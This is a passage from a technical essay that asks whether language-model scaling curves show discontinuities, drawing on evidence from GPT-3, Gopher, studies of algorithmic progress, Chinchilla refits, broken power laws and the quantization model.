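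The commenter then asked why Branwen trusted straight lines when the horizontal axis showed compute but dismissed them when it showed time. One good reason is that a line against compute comes from experiments that hold the method fixed and predicts the performance a given budget will produce, while a line against time also depends on people continuing to pay and to have ideas. But Branwen's complaint that perplexity doesn't reveal abilities applies to both kinds of line, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

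Another participant explained how a large step in size can make smooth curves matter less. Even if skill at arithmetic rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as models grow, developers don't train a model at every point on the curve. A single step can take them from the bottom to halfway up, as happened with arithmetic and GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes the resulting worry that most such hundredfold steps might bring incremental improvement, but one might produce an AI that takes over the world.

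Both sides seem to have had their facts right. GPT-3's loss was on the curve predicted from compute, but it came a year or two earlier than the trend over time predicted. The loss is therefore no evidence that larger models had begun to learn differently. Its early arrival is good evidence that one company's willingness to spend can bring a result forward that much, which also matters to anyone preparing for dangerous systems.

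### Model sizes by date

How early GPT-3 reached its size depends on which trend we extend. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gathered the parameter counts of 238 notable AI models from the 1950s to 2022. Until 2018 the number of parameters doubled about every 39 months, so a tenfold increase took nearly eleven years. From 2018 to 2022 it doubled every 4.2 months, so a tenfold increase took 14 months. GPT-3 narrowly passes the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for discontinuities if we extend the earlier trend, but it was less than a year early if we extend the later one.

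Both baselines are somewhat unfair. GPT-2 and Turing-NLG were already off the old trend, and the new trend includes GPT-3 and later models, which no forecaster could have used in early 2020. Villalobos and colleagues also doubt that the later period had a single trend. They found that model size doubled every eight months among 102 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, but found no clear trend among 27 models with more than 70 billion. At the rate for the smaller models, a tenfold increase in size takes a little over two years.

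Very few models fell between 20 and 70 billion parameters. In 10,000 simulations of steady growth with random scatter, a gap this wide had a probability of around 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 50 for language models alone. Villalobos and colleagues favour two explanations. Beyond about 20 billion parameters, developers have to split training across several groups of processors, which takes a lot of engineering effort however far past the threshold they go. And after GPT-3, anyone who wanted to set a new size record had to exceed 175 billion parameters. On this account, engineering and competition produced the gap in the graph of sizes by date, and the relation between size and loss played no part.

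The date of the acceleration also depends on which quantity is measured. Parameter counts began growing faster in 2018, but earlier work on training compute had found a similar change in 2015. A forecaster using these two measures of training-run size to date a change in the pace of AI progress would get different answers.

### The dispute over Gopher

In December 2021 DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that outperformed GPT-3 in many areas. *Is the scaling race finally on* points out that DeepMind had finished the model a year earlier, so a graph by release date puts Gopher a year too late. In the discussion *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3*, one commenter thought that if the two models had been trained only months apart, the difference between them looked like a substantial discontinuity in training efficiency, but wanted to see long-run data.

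Another commenter asked whether it would count as infinitely fast progress if two people trained models at the same time and one was better. The first commenter replied that two leading models so close in time and so different in performance were evidence of a discontinuity. A third participant said that a model must be compared with the expected trend, not with a single earlier model, because if Gopher had come out one day before GPT-3, GPT-3 would not have set a record and progress would have looked much slower. This participant still thought Gopher was a discontinuity.

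The third participant was right about the method. The rate of progress between two models is the difference in performance divided by the time between them, so we can make it as large as we like by choosing models trained close together. Much of Gopher's gain over GPT-3 was also probably an increase in *A*. The two designs were much alike, and under the corrected Hoffmann equation Gopher's extra parameters alone would lower the loss by only about 0.01 nats. The training data did differ, with books making up 27% of Gopher's text and 16% of GPT-3's, according to the summary by Rohin Shah quoted in New Savanna's *Effects of scaling model parameters, but not number of tokens* (2022). *Import AI 277* (Clark, 2021) also attributes some of the advantage to the dataset, and reports that DeepMind improved performance substantially by selecting text for quality.

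Retro, another model DeepMind released at the same time, raised the question more sharply. It looked up relevant passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens while it predicted text. DeepMind reported that Retro matched GPT-3 while having only 7 billion parameters and using less than a tenth of the training compute. Christiano had recently said he would be surprised if any clever innovation in the next few years was worth more than a fourfold increase in compute, so Retro was a possible counterexample. But one commenter noted that the database contained exact or near-exact copies of some of the test text, and that the improvement looked fairly modest on datasets with less overlap. Another expected a much smaller gain on practical tasks, where users already supply the relevant information. Measuring *A* by loss alone can therefore mislead, since a method can save a great deal of compute on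 one test and little elsewhere.

### Measuring the gain from algorithms and data

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated *A* from published results. They collected the test losses, sizes, training data and dates of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann's equation in which a later publication date works like a larger model and a larger dataset:

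N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0)),

where *Y* is the year of publication, *Y0* a reference year, and *a* and *b* the yearly rates of improvement. Since compute is about 6*ND*, effective compute grows at the rate *a* + *b* even if nobody spends more. If effective size and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with an interval from 2 to 22 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8-fold a year, but anything from 1.5-fold to 64-fold is consistent with the data. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the central estimate gives a total gain of 22,000-fold. The compute actually used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more to performance than efficiency did. Ho and colleagues did not directly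 observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in the data, and they advise caution about the total.

The method is poorly suited to finding breaks because it assumes that *A* grows at a constant rate, so a brief acceleration would show up only as unexplained error. Ho and colleagues did test for a single lasting change in that rate at several possible dates. They found a pronounced speed-up when they split the data at 2017 but only marginal differences at other years, and concluded that the evidence for a drastic acceleration was not strong. They also tried equations in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted about as well, so we can't tell from this data whether better methods moved the scaling curve down or made it steeper.

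The estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that this could bias the result badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the concern, finding that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. Over the period studied, improvements shared by the whole industry added only a 7.5-fold gain, while the compute used by the leading models grew almost 5,000-fold. The calendar trend can therefore jump when a very efficient developer starts training at the largest scale, even if no one invents a better method that year.

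Published estimates of the yearly gain vary widely, partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Algorithmic efficiency | 2- to 6-fold |
| *From AGI to ASI* (2026) | Scores of modern models on several benchmarks | About 6-fold |
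| Epoch AI | All training, including after pretraining | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Epoch AI's figure is a best guess by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study. If compute grows fivefold a year and *A* grows between 2- and 50-fold, effective compute grows between 10- and 250-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the higher rate is 2.4 times the lower. The pace of algorithmic progress and the calendar trend could therefore both double within that range without anyone being able to show the change from these estimates.

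Researchers can also hold compute fixed and see whether later models do better. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score developers could normally reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits this boundary to earlier models and checks it against later ones. The boundary held up well on four of six tasks, with an error below 2%, but it kept moving up in mathematical reasoning. So there may be no single *A* for all abilities, and the calendar trend in mathematics can steepen while trends in some other abilities barely move at the same compute.

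### Separating data from models

An experiment published in September 2026 separated the two ingredients of *A*. The researchers took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, with the recipes running from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. They trained new models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

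At the largest budget, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. "Algorithmic progress" may therefore be a misleading name for gains that came mostly from better text. Measured together, the two reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, not the 44 that multiplying them would give. If the compute needed had halved every eight months, it would have fallen by a factor of about 500.

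The runs were too small to show that the larger estimate is wrong. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of them, and current models use far more. Many changes to training recipes since 2019 were designed to keep very large runs from failing or to handle long texts, so small runs benefit little from them. Small runs may also overstate the benefit of careful data selection, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one might learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but was counterproductive at high compute. The September experiment also left out synthetic data and training after pretraining, and its English multiple-choice questions may favour some datasets over others.

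### Gains that depend on scale

If a method saves more compute in larger runs, *A* depends on *C*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method's reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.06 and a new one's as compute to the power −0.09, and that they perform equally at 10^16 operations. To match the new method, the old one needs 10 times the compute at 10^18 operations and 1,000 times at 10^22. Every tenfold increase in spending then raises *A* by a factor of 3.2, even with no new ideas. A rapid rise in spending therefore also looks like rapid algorithmic progress, and this growth in *A* stops when spending stops growing.

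*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that this happened. It compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's curve was therefore steeper, which conflicts with the 2017 experiments described earlier, in which no change of design altered the exponent. By contrast, most improvements to transformers since 2017 saved about the same share of compute at every size tested.

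They extrapolate to the compute levels of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. About 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes, the move to transformers and the better division of compute between parameters and text that Hoffmann's team recommended. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolate the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in either exponent would change the total a great deal.

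The finding also means that the measured rate of progress depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The series improves in efficiency by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold. Forethought thinks the twofold figure is probably too low, because two other studies found advantages of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute. If the advantage does grow with compute, the comparison with transformers would also show some progress, but the amount would still depend on how fast developers were scaling up.

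A method that looks useless in small experiments could cause sudden progress if nobody tries it at a large scale until compute has grown, because its advantage could already be big by then. Forethought gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that would save a factor of 3 today but a factor of 100 if researchers found it later, with more compute. The trend over calendar time would jump, even though each method's scaling curve was smooth. But the same growth in compute makes such a method harder to miss. As Forethought points out, even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice. A very large jump of this kind therefore requires researchers to keep overlooking a method as its advantage becomes more obvious.

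## Training experiments: does the loss curve bend as models grow?

To test a scaling curve directly, one team has to train models of many sizes by the same method and check whether the largest fall on the curve fitted to the smaller ones. Researchers call such a family of models a scaling ladder. A ladder removes the differences in budget, algorithms and release dates that complicate trends over time, but its results can still mislead. The best-known apparent break, between the ladders of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams, came from how Kaplan's team counted parameters and set up its small runs.

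### Two ladders that disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues, whose models had up to 1.5 billion parameters, concluded that the best model size grows as training compute to the power 0.73. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, with models of up to 16 billion parameters, got an exponent of about 0.50, so size and text should each grow 3.2-fold for the same increase in compute. Their loss curves also differed, with loss falling as compute to the power −0.057 in Kaplan's law and reducible loss falling as compute to the power −0.155 in Hoffmann's, or −0.178 after the later correction. Someone who trusted both teams could have concluded that larger models gain about three times as much from extra compute, which would be a break towards faster improvement.

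*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) showed that a single curve could produce both results. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. In Pearce and Song's approximation, a network with a billion other parameters has about 47 million embedding parameters, but a network with a million other parameters has almost five million. Leaving them out greatly understates the size of small models and the computation needed to train them, which bends the lower end of the graph.

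Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's equation to generate artificial results for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left out the embeddings and fitted a power law. The exponent for model size was 0.74 with Hoffmann's published constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. The exponent for loss was about −0.07, close to Kaplan's, partly because Kaplan's formula has no loss floor. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent for model size of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

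In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then removed its differences from Hoffmann's one at a time. They used over 900 training runs in all. The table gives their results on one of two datasets, and the other gave similar figures.

| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
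|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

During warm-up, the opening stretch of training, the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, and the smallest models reached their best stopping point before it ended. The large batch size also hurt small models, because it left them only a few hundred updates.

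Hoffmann's team had blamed the disagreement on the learning-rate schedule, but matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without any decay. Pearce and Song also found in small experiments that the schedule mattered little. They disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much of the gap comes from how parameters are counted, partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the 0.73, which Kaplan's team had already adjusted for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88.

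The mistake in Hoffmann's fit also affected the exponent for model size. One of the team's three methods put the exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had fewer than 500. The fitting program also stopped too early each time the team refitted resampled data to measure the uncertainty, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting values. The faulty fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20. The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and agrees with the ratio of 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* later altered Hoffmann's analysis in several ways and confirmed its main advice.

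Poor training settings can also put a false bend in the loss curve itself. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small compute budgets but by very little at large ones. A team that neglected them would get poor results mainly from its small models, and could mistake the larger models' better results for unusually fast progress with size. In the same experiments, a power law with a floor extrapolated well from the tuned runs and poorly from the others.

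### Predicting the loss of larger models

A curve's fit to existing results is weak evidence, because the analyst chose the curve to fit them. Predicting the loss of a larger model is a harder test. Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the compute of the largest runs in their fit, and its loss of 2.943 lay on the predicted trend.

OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss extrapolated much further. The company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run, and tested it on internal code outside the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

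This is strong evidence against a large break anywhere in those four orders of magnitude, at least for predicting code, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. If the exponent had changed from −0.18 to −0.20 at a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, the reducible loss would have ended up 9% lower than predicted. For a reducible loss of 0.1 nats, that is a difference of less than 0.01 nats.

The most detailed recent tests are in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026). The researchers used two large grids of training runs that varied model size and the amount of training text separately. One was an existing public grid of 404 combinations, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The other was their own grid of 134 combinations, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. They fitted equations to the smaller runs and used them to predict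 the rest, including a few runs larger than any in either grid.

Hoffmann's equation assumes that model size and text reduce the loss independently, because it adds one term for each. Videau and colleagues found that increasing both together helps more than this assumption allows. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power *k*:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

When *k* is 1, this is Hoffmann's equation. The table shows the average percentage error of each version.

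| Runs predicted | Hoffmann's equation | With the extra exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Public grid, larger models | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Public grid, more text | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Public grid, seven runs of up to 25 billion parameters | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Meta's grid, larger models | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Meta's grid, more text | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Meta's grid, three runs of up to 10.8 billion parameters | 5.2% | 0.7% |

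Small errors in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. For a model with a loss of 2.12, of which 0.30 is reducible, the corrected Hoffmann equation implies that lowering the loss by 1% takes 1.5 times the compute, and lowering it by 5% takes over 11 times. An analyst who relied on Hoffmann's equation could therefore have seen Meta's three largest models miss the forecast by the equivalent of a tenfold difference in compute, and called it a break. But a smooth curve with one more parameter predicts the same models to within 1%, so the miss came from the equation and not from a change at that size.

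None of these scaling experiments, from Kaplan's to Meta's, has produced a clear break towards faster improvement in pretraining loss. They show gradual curvature, which can be explained by a floor on the loss, poor training settings or a slightly wrong equation for the curve.

### How much the data leave open

Even with the right equation, different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's equation to four published ladders, including the data behind Besiroglu's correction and the ladder for Meta's Llama 3. They used the standard method, which starts an optimisation program from many points and keeps the best result. Then they searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic predictions for budgets up to 300 times the largest in the ladder.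 The two predictions of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

Some of this range comes from careless fitting. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, so a better fitting program would rule out many of the alternatives. But in an artificial example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible still gave compute estimates that differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of good fits, and provide a method guaranteed to find its limits. A new model that beats one published line by the equivalent of ten times the compute may be well inside that range.

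*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) identifies a common cause of the ambiguity. Many teams train every model in a series with the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. Model size and the amount of training text then grow in proportion, and because their exponents are nearly equal, researchers can't tell from the results which of the two lowered the loss.

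Models trained at a single ratio of tokens to parameters may not reveal how loss will change at a different ratio. In a simplified version of the corrected Hoffmann equation, with both exponents set to 0.36, reducible loss is A/N^0.36 + B/D^0.36, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, A = 482 and B = 2,085 give a reducible loss of 1,191/N^0.36 at every model size, and so do A = 800 and B = 1,150. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair gives 792/N^0.36 and the second gives 971/N^0.36. If the first pair is true and a forecaster has settled on the second after testing only the lower ratio, models trained at the higher ratio will have a reducible loss 18% lower than expected. That would look like a jump, but the forecaster had never tested a change in the ratio.

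Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters to compare ladder designs. In 97.3% of comparisons, designs that varied the ratio more freely were better at predicting held-out models. They also checked 24 published ladders against a mathematical test of whether their ratios varied enough. Hoffmann's passed, but 13 failed, including three that used only one ratio. Most failed narrowly, so those ladders' results are still usable. The experiments don't show how serious the problem is for much larger models.

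A ladder with a fixed ratio can still predict a larger model that uses the same ratio, because the data do determine the combined constant (1,191 in the example). This may help explain how OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss across four orders of magnitude of compute, while general-purpose fits become very uncertain at 300 times the compute. OpenAI needed to fit only three constants for a single training recipe, whereas Hoffmann's equation has five.

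### Real bends

Some loss curves change direction. In double descent, the loss on new examples falls as models grow, then rises, then falls again. The rise usually comes at about the size where a model can only just fit every training example, including the misleading ones. Such a model has almost no freedom in how it fits them and tends to do badly on new examples. A much larger model can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother fit.

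Researchers have seen double descent in transformers that translate between languages, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* needed two breaks to describe one such curve. Hoffmann's equation cannot describe such a curve, because the loss it predicts always falls as *N* grows. Double descent matters less for the largest language models, which have usually trained on so much text, with so little repetition, that they are far from fitting all of it exactly. It would matter more if developers ran short of text and kept enlarging their models.

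A shortage of text also causes a more ordinary bend in the loss curve. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to about four times is almost as good as training on new text, but further repetition helps less and less. If developers ran out of new text, repeating old text would therefore delay the plateau in loss but not prevent it.

Careful data selection can bend a curve the other way. In image-recognition experiments published in 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues ranked training examples by difficulty and discarded the less useful ones. When they chose the best selection for each dataset size, the error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. However, the amount they discarded changed along the curve, whereas a scaling curve requires a fixed method. The result gives no reason to expect a bend when a developer merely trains a larger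 model on unselected data.

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Mixture-of-experts models again raise the question of which parameters to count. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion of them per token can be plotted at either size. If a graph of loss against total parameters has dense models at smaller sizes and mixture-of-experts models at larger ones, improvement will appear to slow at the switch, because the mixture-of-experts models make less use of each parameter. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* successfully extrapolated curves for mixture-of-experts models when each graph used a consistent measure of size.

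Reinforcement learning, a later stage that reinforces a model's successful attempts at problems, is harder to compare with pretraining. Its usual measure is the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 models, mainly of 1 and 4 billion parameters, and followed them through all the stages. The accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model stopped improving after 8 to 16 passes through the same set of reinforcement-learning problems.

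The flattening combined two opposite trends. After four passes, the number of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell, but on the problems it could solve, a growing share of its attempts were correct. Reinforcement learning was mostly making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Because the experiment varied the amount of training and not the size of the model, it can't show whether returns to reinforcement learning would change suddenly in larger models.

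Pretraining also helped models unevenly in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. Doubling the pretraining text from 80 to 160 billion tokens raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 13% to 26%, scored by the majority answer among 16 attempts and before any reinforcement learning. A model a quarter the size stayed at 14%. Quadrupling model size therefore brought no improvement with 80 billion tokens but nearly doubled the score with 160 billion. An experiment that varies only model size can show a plateau or a leap, depending on how much text the models are trained on.

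### A formula for curves with breaks

With one break, the smoothly broken power law from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* is

y = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c × f).

Here *y* is the loss or another measure of error, and *x* is model size, data or training compute. The constant *a* is the floor, *b* sets the height of the curve, and *c0* sets the steepness of its first part. The break comes at *x* = *d*. The constant *c* is the change in steepness, positive if improvement becomes faster and negative if it becomes slower. The constant *f* controls how gradual the change is, and small values make it sharp.

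Far below the break, *x*/*d* is tiny, the last bracket is almost exactly 1, and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law with a floor. Far above the break, the 1 in the bracket is negligible and the bracket is approximately (*x*/*d*)^(−*c*), so the exponent changes from −*c0* to −(*c0* + *c*). Each further break adds another bracket as a factor, with its own three constants.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* compared this equation with four older ones by fitting each to results from smaller amounts of training data and predicting the results for larger amounts. The new equation gave the best predictions on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next-best equations did so on 14% and 10%. On one image task, the prediction error was about 13% for a power law with a floor and 0.7% for the new equation.

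The broken law's advantage almost disappears for language-model loss. Across five cases, its errors were 0.04% to 0.10%, compared with 0.03% to 0.17% for a power law with a floor, and it gave the best prediction in three. If language-model loss regularly had sharp breaks, an equation designed for breaks should have been much more accurate than the power law.

Most of the successful predictions also started from data that included the region around a break. In the paper's experiment on four-digit addition, small transformers learned to add from datasets of different sizes, and each point on the graph averaged more than 1,000 runs. The curve became steeper at about 415 training examples, but the equation could predict the rest of the curve only if its data included results from training sets of at least 720 examples. In a simulation with all the noise removed, it still needed results from sets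 of about 415 examples, roughly where the break occurs.

To see why from the formula, suppose *c0* and *c* are both 0.18, so the slope doubles at the break. The table shows how far the reducible loss falls below the old line at different sizes, for a gradual break and a sharp one.

| Size relative to the break | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.2% | less than 0.0001% |
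| One tenth | 1.7% | less than 0.0001% |
| At the break | 12% | 2.5% |
| Ten times | 35% | 34% |

If the reducible loss is 0.3 nats, the 1.7% difference is about 0.005 nats. That is smaller than the uncertainty of roughly 0.01 in each loss that Besiroglu and colleagues read from Hoffmann's published graph. No realistic experiment could detect any sign of the sharp break using models a tenth of the size at which it occurs. A smooth curve up to today's largest models is therefore good evidence that they haven't passed a large break, but almost no evidence about whether there is a sharp one at ten times their size.

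### Telling a break from noise

An equation with breaks will always fit at least as well as one without, and with enough breaks it can follow any smooth curve. The analyst therefore needs a penalty for extra constants. One common choice, the Bayesian information criterion, is

n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n),

where *n* is the number of results, *k* the number of constants, and RSS the sum of the squared errors. The equation with the lower score wins. Adding one break adds three constants. With 30 results, the break has to cut the squared errors by at least 29% to pay for itself, and with eight results it has to cut them by 54%.

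This calculation assumes independent errors, which repeated measurements from one training run don't have. The analyst also usually chooses the location of the break after seeing the data, which makes ordinary significance tests overstate the evidence for a break. A better check is to simulate many ladders from a smooth curve with realistic noise, find the best-fitting break in each, and count how often it is at least as strong as the one in the real data.

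The most convincing evidence is still a correct prediction for larger models. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* suggests leaving out the largest few results, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the results left out. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which studies models that predict what a robot will see next, similarly leaves out whole model sizes. It fits several equations, including one with a single break, to 47 saved versions of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then tests them on 33 saved versions of models with 4 and 8 billion. Because those 33 results come from only two sizes, they are better evidence of the curve's level than of its slope.

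Repeating runs with different random starting values shows how much the loss varies by chance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends doing this, leaving some model sizes out of the fit to test its predictions, and checking the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted losses. The residuals should scatter around zero if the curve has the right shape, but if they drift steadily in one direction among the largest models, the slope or the floor is probably wrong.

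Confidence intervals need to cover the whole curve, not just its constants. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated theirs by drawing 4,000 random samples from the 240 runs, with repeats allowed, and fitting the equation to each. The same procedure can give a range of predicted losses for a larger model, and only a result outside that range would suggest a break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) instead trains a network to produce a range of plausible continuations, and tests it on curves that include double descent. Both approaches depend on which curve shapes the analyst allowed in advance, so neither can reliably estimate the probability of a break of an unforeseen kind.

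A turn towards slower improvement is the hardest break to identify, because a curve approaching its floor looks much the same. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted two equations to the same training runs. A single power law gave a floor of 1.042, while the sum of two power laws, one steep and one gradual, gave a floor of 0.106. The second equation fitted the smallest and largest runs better, but the two imply very different amounts of remaining improvement.

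Training larger models would eventually settle the question, since the second equation allows the loss to fall well below 1.042. A test that takes less compute is to measure the loss of the same models on several kinds of text. The floor differs between kinds of text, so if a floor causes the flattening, the curves should flatten at different model sizes. If they all flatten at the same size, the cause is more likely to be something in the training.

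## Theory and small models: how sudden learning can add up to a smooth curve

A scaling ladder measures the average loss over a lot of text, and an average can change smoothly even if everything that goes into it changes suddenly. A town's electricity use rises gradually in the evening, although each lamp switches on instantly, because people turn on their lamps at different times. If language models learn in the same way, a smooth loss curve is compatible with any number of sudden new abilities, and is much weaker evidence of gradual progress.

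### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of scaling curves. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers, and that a model either has a piece or lacks it. They call the pieces quanta, but "skills" will do here. They also assume that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. The *k*th skill on the list is useful for a randomly chosen prediction with probability

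p_k = k^(−(a+1)) / ζ(a+1).

The constant *a* is positive, and ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^(−(a+1)) over all *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each prediction depends on one skill, and lacking that skill adds one nat to the loss on that prediction. A model with the first *n* skills has a reducible loss equal to the sum of p_k over all the skills after the *n*th. For large *n*, this sum is close to the area under the curve k^(−(a+1)) from *n* to infinity, divided by ζ(a+1). The area is n^(−a)/a, so the reducible loss falls as a power law, n^(−a), even though the model learned each skill in a single step.

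The table works this out for *a* = 0.4.

| Skills learned | Reducible loss | Loss ÷ row above | Share of the remaining loss that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.314 | | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.41 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.40 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.004% |

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N*, and the loss falls as N^(−a). For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill. Rarer skills therefore need larger datasets, and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With *a* = 0.4, using ten times as many parameters cuts the reducible loss to 40% of its original value, and using ten times as much data cuts it to 52%.

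In this model, the total loss curve breaks only if the skill frequencies depart from the power law. If many skills were about equally useful, models would learn them all at about the same size, and the loss would drop steeply there. The curve would also steepen if the list of skills ran out. With only 500 skills, going from 200 to 400 would cut the reducible loss to about a fifth, compared with about three quarters on an endless list. This break towards faster improvement would come from finishing the list, not from a new way of learning. A single skill, like the arithmetic in Branwen's example, hardly changes the average. If it lowers the loss by one nat on one token in a thousand, the average loss falls by only 0.001 nats.

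Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem called sparse parity. The network receives a string of 100 random bits and must output whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. They made 500 such tasks, each with its own three positions, and added extra bits to indicate which task to do. The frequencies of the tasks followed the power law with *a* = 0.4. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on up to 5 million examples. The average loss fell along power laws close to the predicted ones. On any single task, however, networks failed below roughly a certain size and succeeded above it. Because the researchers built the problem to satisfy their assumptions, the result shows that the mechanism can work but not that language satisfies the same assumptions.

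For real language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models trained on about 300 billion tokens, and measured the loss of seven models on some 10 million tokens of new text. The losses of the six smaller models, which start at 19 million parameters, followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest, with 6.4 billion, did not fit the line, and they left it out. One misfit at the end of the range is too little to establish a break. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. On most, it improved at several sizes, as it would if the prediction drew on several skills. Gradual learning would produce the same pattern, and they concede that it may be the simpler explanation. With one run per size, some of the sharp drops could also be noise.

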